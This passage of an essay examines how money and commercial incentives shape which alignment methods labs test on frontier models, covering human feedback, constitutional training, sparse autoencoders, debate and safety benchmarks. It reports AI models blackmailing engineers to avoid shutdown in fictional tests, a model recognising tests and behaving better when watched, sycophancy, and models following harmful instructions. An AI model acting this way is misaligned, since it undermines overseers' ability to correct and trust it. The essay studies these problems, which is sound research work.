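None of these sums would pay for one such run, let alone the experiments before it. LawZero could afford to pretrain a large model by cheaper methods, since DeepSeek's final run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, but V3 is now two years old.

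Groups with less money can still do a lot with open-weight models. In a common format, a model takes about 2 bytes of memory per parameter to run, so one with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. That may be one reason so many small groups use models of about that size.

Changing a model takes more memory. Standard methods for retraining a whole model need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 200 such chips. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $67,000 a week. An average Alignment Project grant could cover a few weeks of that, though the team would also need engineers who know how to run such a cluster. Cheaper methods adjust only a small part of the model. Small groups are therefore mainly unable to afford pretraining, which rules out methods that have to start at that stage.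 Scientist AI's sorting of the data might be one of them.

Researchers can also question closed models without seeing inside them. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks whether existing frontier models already have a kind of consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. The test relies on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is a statement and each z is a possible explanation. Suppose a model assigns a 60 percent chance to a machine having a leak and a 40 percent chance to it having an electrical fault. It assigns a 90 percent chance to the machine stopping today if it has a leak and 20 percent if the fault is electrical. Its overall estimate of the chance that the machine stops today should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent. If it answers 40 percent when asked for that chance directly, its answers depend on how the researcher asks, and a guardrail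 built on them could be unreliable.

Tests like this need only ordinary paid access. Inspecting or retraining a closed model requires the lab's permission, which the lab can refuse or withdraw. A small group with that permission may be able to study frontier models more closely than a richer group without it, but the lab can then influence which methods outsiders try.

### Whether short grants end the right projects

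Donors who give short grants can argue, as investors who pay in stages do, that they are stopping research that isn't working. ARIA's decision supports this argument, because it paid for a few months of proposals and then kept £18 million that it no longer thought worth spending on the original plan. This is how staged investment should work, although ARIA changed its mind because of progress elsewhere, not because of anything the five teams had found.

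MIRI had enough money to continue its 2017 programme but stopped it anyway, so a long runway doesn't necessarily keep a failed project going. It then spent at least $5.4 million a year while it looked for a better plan. A donor who gave one year at a time could have moved some of that money to another group sooner, but doing so might have prevented whatever MIRI found next.

The FTX collapse cut off good and bad projects alike, because the money was lost for reasons unrelated to the research, so it is not evidence for short grants. An expiring grant ends weak work selectively only if someone competent reviews the results and can fund the next stage.

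LawZero is the strongest example in favor of giving research groups more time. Its initial funding would have lasted until about December 2026, and it doesn't expect to demonstrate working products until 2027. Without more funding, it would have closed before anyone knew whether its Scientist AI worked. Two governments agreed to fund it before seeing that result, so funders don't always require early success. However, LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and a less famous researcher with the same idea would probably have needed early results.

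## Which alignment methods have been tried on the largest models

LawZero hasn't yet published a test of Scientist AI on a large model. OpenAI described a training method in March 2022 and was using it in ChatGPT before the end of the year. Money may be one reason for the difference, but methods also differ in how well they work and how easy they are to test.

Three factors probably determine whether a lab tries an alignment method on its largest models. A lab has more reason to adopt a method that also improves its product. It can more easily find the compute for a method that adds little to the cost of training. And researchers have to be able to test the method on the models they have, which is hard if its purpose is to control models much smarter than people. Funding directly affects the first two factors, but whether a method can be tested depends mostly on how capable current models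 are.

### Training from human feedback

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, from a set of about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A separate reward model learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

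P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point means about 73 percent and a lead of three points about 95 percent. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores. The contractors didn't have to read those answers, because the reward model stood in for them.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The cost of running such a model grows roughly with its size, so OpenAI could give customers answers they liked better at around a hundredth of the cost. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information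 about half as often in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied.

Alignment training for the largest InstructGPT model added less than 2 percent to the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days and the imitation step took 4.9, while pretraining had taken 3,640.

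Ouyang and colleagues considered whether labs would adopt the method. At first, the training made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests. They call such a loss an alignment tax, and warn that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". Mixing some pretraining text into the last step removed most of the loss.

The method suited OpenAI's business partly because OpenAI built it around its customers. Most of the training prompts came from people using its models, so InstructGPT learned to do what those people found useful. After this training, the model would also follow harmful instructions. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work on improving current models doesn't directly address problems that will arise only with superhuman ones.

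OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used versions of human feedback to train their chatbots, so the method has clearly reached the largest models. They don't publish its current cost. Labs have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning to teach models reasoning and coding, so the 2 percent figure is a poor guide to what they spend now. Outsiders also can't tell how much of that training is for alignment.

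### Training on a written constitution

Training a model with human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of human judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments about harm with a model's own, guided by a short list of written principles that Anthropic calls a constitution.

Constitutional AI starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which might suggest an app when asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers tell the model to criticise its answer according to one of a set of written principles, then rewrite it. They can repeat this with other principles, chosen at random, before training the model on the final versions. In a second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on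 human judgments of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT.

Bai and colleagues tested Constitutional AI on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human judgments of harm.

The method also improved the product. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The new one explained its objections instead, and the company could change the rules without collecting new judgments from crowdworkers. But Bai and colleagues also wanted to learn how AI could help supervise models that people can't supervise alone, which was a longer-term safety aim.

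Constitutional training may look worse in tests on small models than it really is, because larger models were better at recognising harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the method can make models less helpful and that its synthetic training data can badly damage small ones, as happened with an 8-billion-parameter model. A group that could afford only small models might therefore get poor results and wrongly drop the method.

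Anthropic has trained Claude with constitutional methods since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, and said the constitution now played an even more central role in training. Claude uses the constitution to write and rank example answers for training later versions. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had already confirmed that such a document was used in training Claude Opus 4.5. The constitution applies to models for general use, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

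*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence of what this training does. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in these tests they worked as agents with tools such as email.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. This only cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also discussed the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1 percent. The researchers got the same improvement with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In a separate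 experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

These are tiny amounts of text compared with the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a frontier model. The work also helps Anthropic sell agents. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods have substantially improved Claude models since Opus 4.5, but Anthropic made other training changes at the same time, and the researchers don't say how much each contributed.

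Other developers use related methods. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles based on Swiss constitutional values. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall its written safety rules and think them through before answering, which it calls deliberative alignment. Anthropic compared one of its methods with a version of deliberative alignment that used only the imitation stage, testing both on two open-weight models of 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's method, which first teaches the model what the rules mean, cut bad behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. The imitation stage alone cut it to 48 and 14 percent. The comparison doesn't show how well OpenAI's full method works.

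### Sparse autoencoders

Human feedback and constitutional training change how a model behaves, whereas interpretability might detect a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest people are watching.

As a language model reads, it represents the text at each point as a list of several thousand numbers, x. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild x by adding up a few items from a large dictionary:

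x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary may have millions of features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so most f values are zero. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept a person can recognise, such as a city or a bug in code.

Labs tried sparse autoencoders on very large models while the method was still new. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI researchers, including Sutskever and Leike, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute, which showed that the autoencoder had lost a lot of information. Anthropic estimated that finding every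 feature in its model with this method would take far more compute than training the model had.

### Why Google DeepMind gave them lower priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they were useful for a practical task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that simpler tools did better.

The researchers trained detectors to spot harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They used about 4,000 requests for training, some of which included known tricks for getting round safeguards. They tested the detectors on nearly 4,000 requests from other sources, with different tricks. Some of the test requests looked harmful but weren't, such as one to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

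The simpler tool was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and learns the weights from labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction of x instead of x itself, which suggests that the autoencoder discards some relevant information.

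The autoencoders did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a detector could have learned that difference instead of recognising harm.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their result wasn't enough by itself to justify changing direction, but other groups had also been disappointed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that adding autoencoders didn't consistently improve on simple methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9 percent of those features.

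Google DeepMind's decision to cut back its work on autoencoders is good evidence that a lab can scale down a safety method for scientific reasons. The team reported the experiments behind the decision and gave no financial reason, and Google was paying its costs. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as a tool and said that others should continue to study their limits.

### Interpretability in use

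Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained how Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses its work. It looks for problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, suit its skills and can be tested on current models. It gives an open-ended idea about two weeks before checking for a useful result. The team sets this deadline itself, but the deadline should favour early results much as staged investment does. But Nanda also said that researchers can test a much wider range of problems than a year earlier, because models have improved.

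Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in safety tests, but it had often realised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers had the model read that it was in a test, then that it was talking to a real user, and compared the numbers inside it in the two cases. They subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop it from believing it was in a test, so they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda argued that ambitious attempts to understand a whole model, long the field's main aim, had contributed nothing to this work.

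Investors have also funded interpretability directly. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that tries to explain why AI models behave as they do, raised $50 million in April 2025, and Anthropic is one of its backers. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI.

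The possible price suggests that explaining a model's behaviour has become commercially valuable, at least to a lab that needs to explain a serious failure. It is weaker evidence that Goodfire's methods work, since a buyer might also pay for scarce researchers, as Microsoft did at Inflection.

### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so training models to win debates would also train them to be honest.

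Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with 1,024 steps, too long for the judge to check. One debater states the result, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In OpenAI's early experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could sometimes make an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error.

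Debate also makes training more expensive. A ten-round debate between two debaters takes 20 speeches and a verdict for each example, while the last step of training from human feedback takes one answer and one score. A lab could use shorter debates, but the judge would then have to check longer pieces of the argument.

Researchers have tested debate with models near the frontier at the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models including GPT-4 Turbo debate questions about long stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Google DeepMind tested debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues,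 2024). Debate helped weaker models judge questions about texts they couldn't see, but on other tasks it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

Neither experiment used reinforcement learning to train the models to win debates, which is the central part of the proposal. Researchers at New York University did train a model this way, also in 2024, and judges became slightly more accurate, but the model had only 8 billion parameters.

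No frontier lab appears to have said that it trains a released model through debate, or explained why it doesn't. Labs do use a simpler method, in which a model criticises answers. Constitutional training relies on this method, and in 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out bugs to the people who rate ChatGPT's code.

### The methods compared

| Method | Largest known test | Commercial benefit | Reason given where work slowed |
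|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Released frontier models | High: models follow instructions | Has not slowed |
| Constitutional training | Released Claude models | High: fewer evasive answers, more reliable agents | Has not slowed |
| Sparse autoencoders | Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and other frontier models | Low so far: finding flaws in data and models | Simple probes did better |
| Removing a model's awareness of tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Indirect: more reliable safety tests | Has not slowed |
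| Debate | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training through debate | Unclear | None published |
| Weak-to-strong training | GPT-4, in experiments | Unclear | OpenAI closed the team |
| Scientist AI | No published test of a trained model | Possible: a guardrail to sell | Work continues |
| Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper | None | Possible: safer control of power grids and similar systems | ARIA expected ordinary models to gain most of the abilities needed |

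The alignment methods regularly used on the largest models add little to the cost of training or testing them. Human feedback and constitutional training also help sell the product, and removing a model's awareness that it is being tested costs almost nothing.

The table can include only what labs have made public. A lab may have tried debate on its largest model without success and never reported it. Labs also rarely publish which alignment methods they considered and rejected, or how much compute they gave each method. Outsiders therefore learn much more about the methods labs use than about the ones they drop.

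### Safety scores that rise with capability

A lab that wants to show its funders progress on safety needs a metric that improves. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than a model's capability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics and reading. As a capability score, they used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, on which higher scores always mean safer behaviour, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

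| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round safeguards | −31.4% |
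| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. A lab could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They blame this on public relations and on researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants, so dependence on donors can distort research too.

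Khan and colleagues used questions from the QuALITY test in their debates. Researchers use QuALITY to study how people could supervise stronger models, but a higher score on the test itself mostly reflects better reading. A debate experiment avoids this problem if it compares the same judge with and without a debate.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If truthfulness improves as models grow, customers still benefit, and safety researchers can work on something else. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would raise the correlation even if capability doesn't itself improve safety scores. The study only tested models from 2024 or earlier and didn't cover interpretability.

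The most important benchmarks for funding are those on which more capable models do worse, because making models larger won't fix the problems they measure. Labs have commercial and legal reasons to stop their models from helping to make weapons. They have a weaker commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, because users often like it.

### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects labs choose to research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and identifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

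Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4 percent of their generative AI papers, compared with 6 percent of universities' papers, dealt with risks that arise once people use a model, such as misinformation, persuasion, and mistakes in medicine or finance. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 9 company papers on medical uses and 53 from universities. The companies had 6 on behaviour such as sycophancy and persuasion, and neither group had any on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

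Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms people. They also blame the belief that future AI could cause a catastrophe, which leads researchers to focus on the model instead of how people use it. If investors were the main influence, however, we would expect companies to neglect work on distant catastrophes too, because it brings in no revenue soon.

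The difference between 4 and 6 percent is small, and universities have no product to protect. Much of the gap more likely exists because companies hold the records of how people use their models, so few outsiders can study the subject. Companies also devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for universities. This counts against a simple claim that commercial pressure drives out safety research.

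But the study's definition of alignment includes making models functional and helpful, so some of those papers probably describe product improvements. Strauss and colleagues assigned each paper to one category using keywords and a language model that was given only titles and abstracts. Some papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment. The study also covers only published research, and a company may investigate addiction privately because the results could be used against it in court.

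### Whether methods spread because they worked

The main non-financial explanation is that labs use the methods that work. Human feedback and constitutional training did well in tests, while sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simpler tool and debate gave mixed results, so a lab with unlimited money might well have made the same choices.

Commercial needs influenced which alignment methods counted as successful. OpenAI judged InstructGPT by how much contractors liked its answers to customers' prompts. A method that made models more honest about things people can't check might score no better on that test, and might score worse if the contractors preferred confident wrong answers.

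The two explanations make different predictions about some methods. Anthropic removed Claude's awareness of tests, a change no customer would notice, which suggests that labs don't adopt only what helps them sell, at least when a method is cheap. The financial explanation would gain support from a method that did very well in small tests but never got a large one, was expensive to scale up and had no commercial use. None of the methods in the table clearly fits that description. Debate comes closest, but its results give a lab a scientific reason to hesitate.

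The lack of such a case is only moderately reassuring. Small tests can't show whether some methods work, and a method that has to begin in pretraining may never produce the early result that would persuade a lab to fund it. Those methods would be missing from the record whether they were good or bad.

### Customers' demand for reliability

A more optimistic argument is that customers will pay for safety research because they want reliable models. Ouyang and colleagues found that spending on alignment helped OpenAI's customers more than spending on a larger model. Businesses also want reliable models because they worry about agents leaking secrets. The argument holds for a large part of safety research and explains why human feedback and constitutional training have never lacked compute.

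It works less well for failures that customers can't see or don't mind. Strauss and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on such preferences can make a model more sycophantic while customers report that it has improved.

Customers can also mistake a narrow fix for a general one. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike those it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who saw only the blackmail score would have had no reason to ask for further work. Anthropic's researchers kept working because they ran broader tests and thought the narrow training had hidden the problem.
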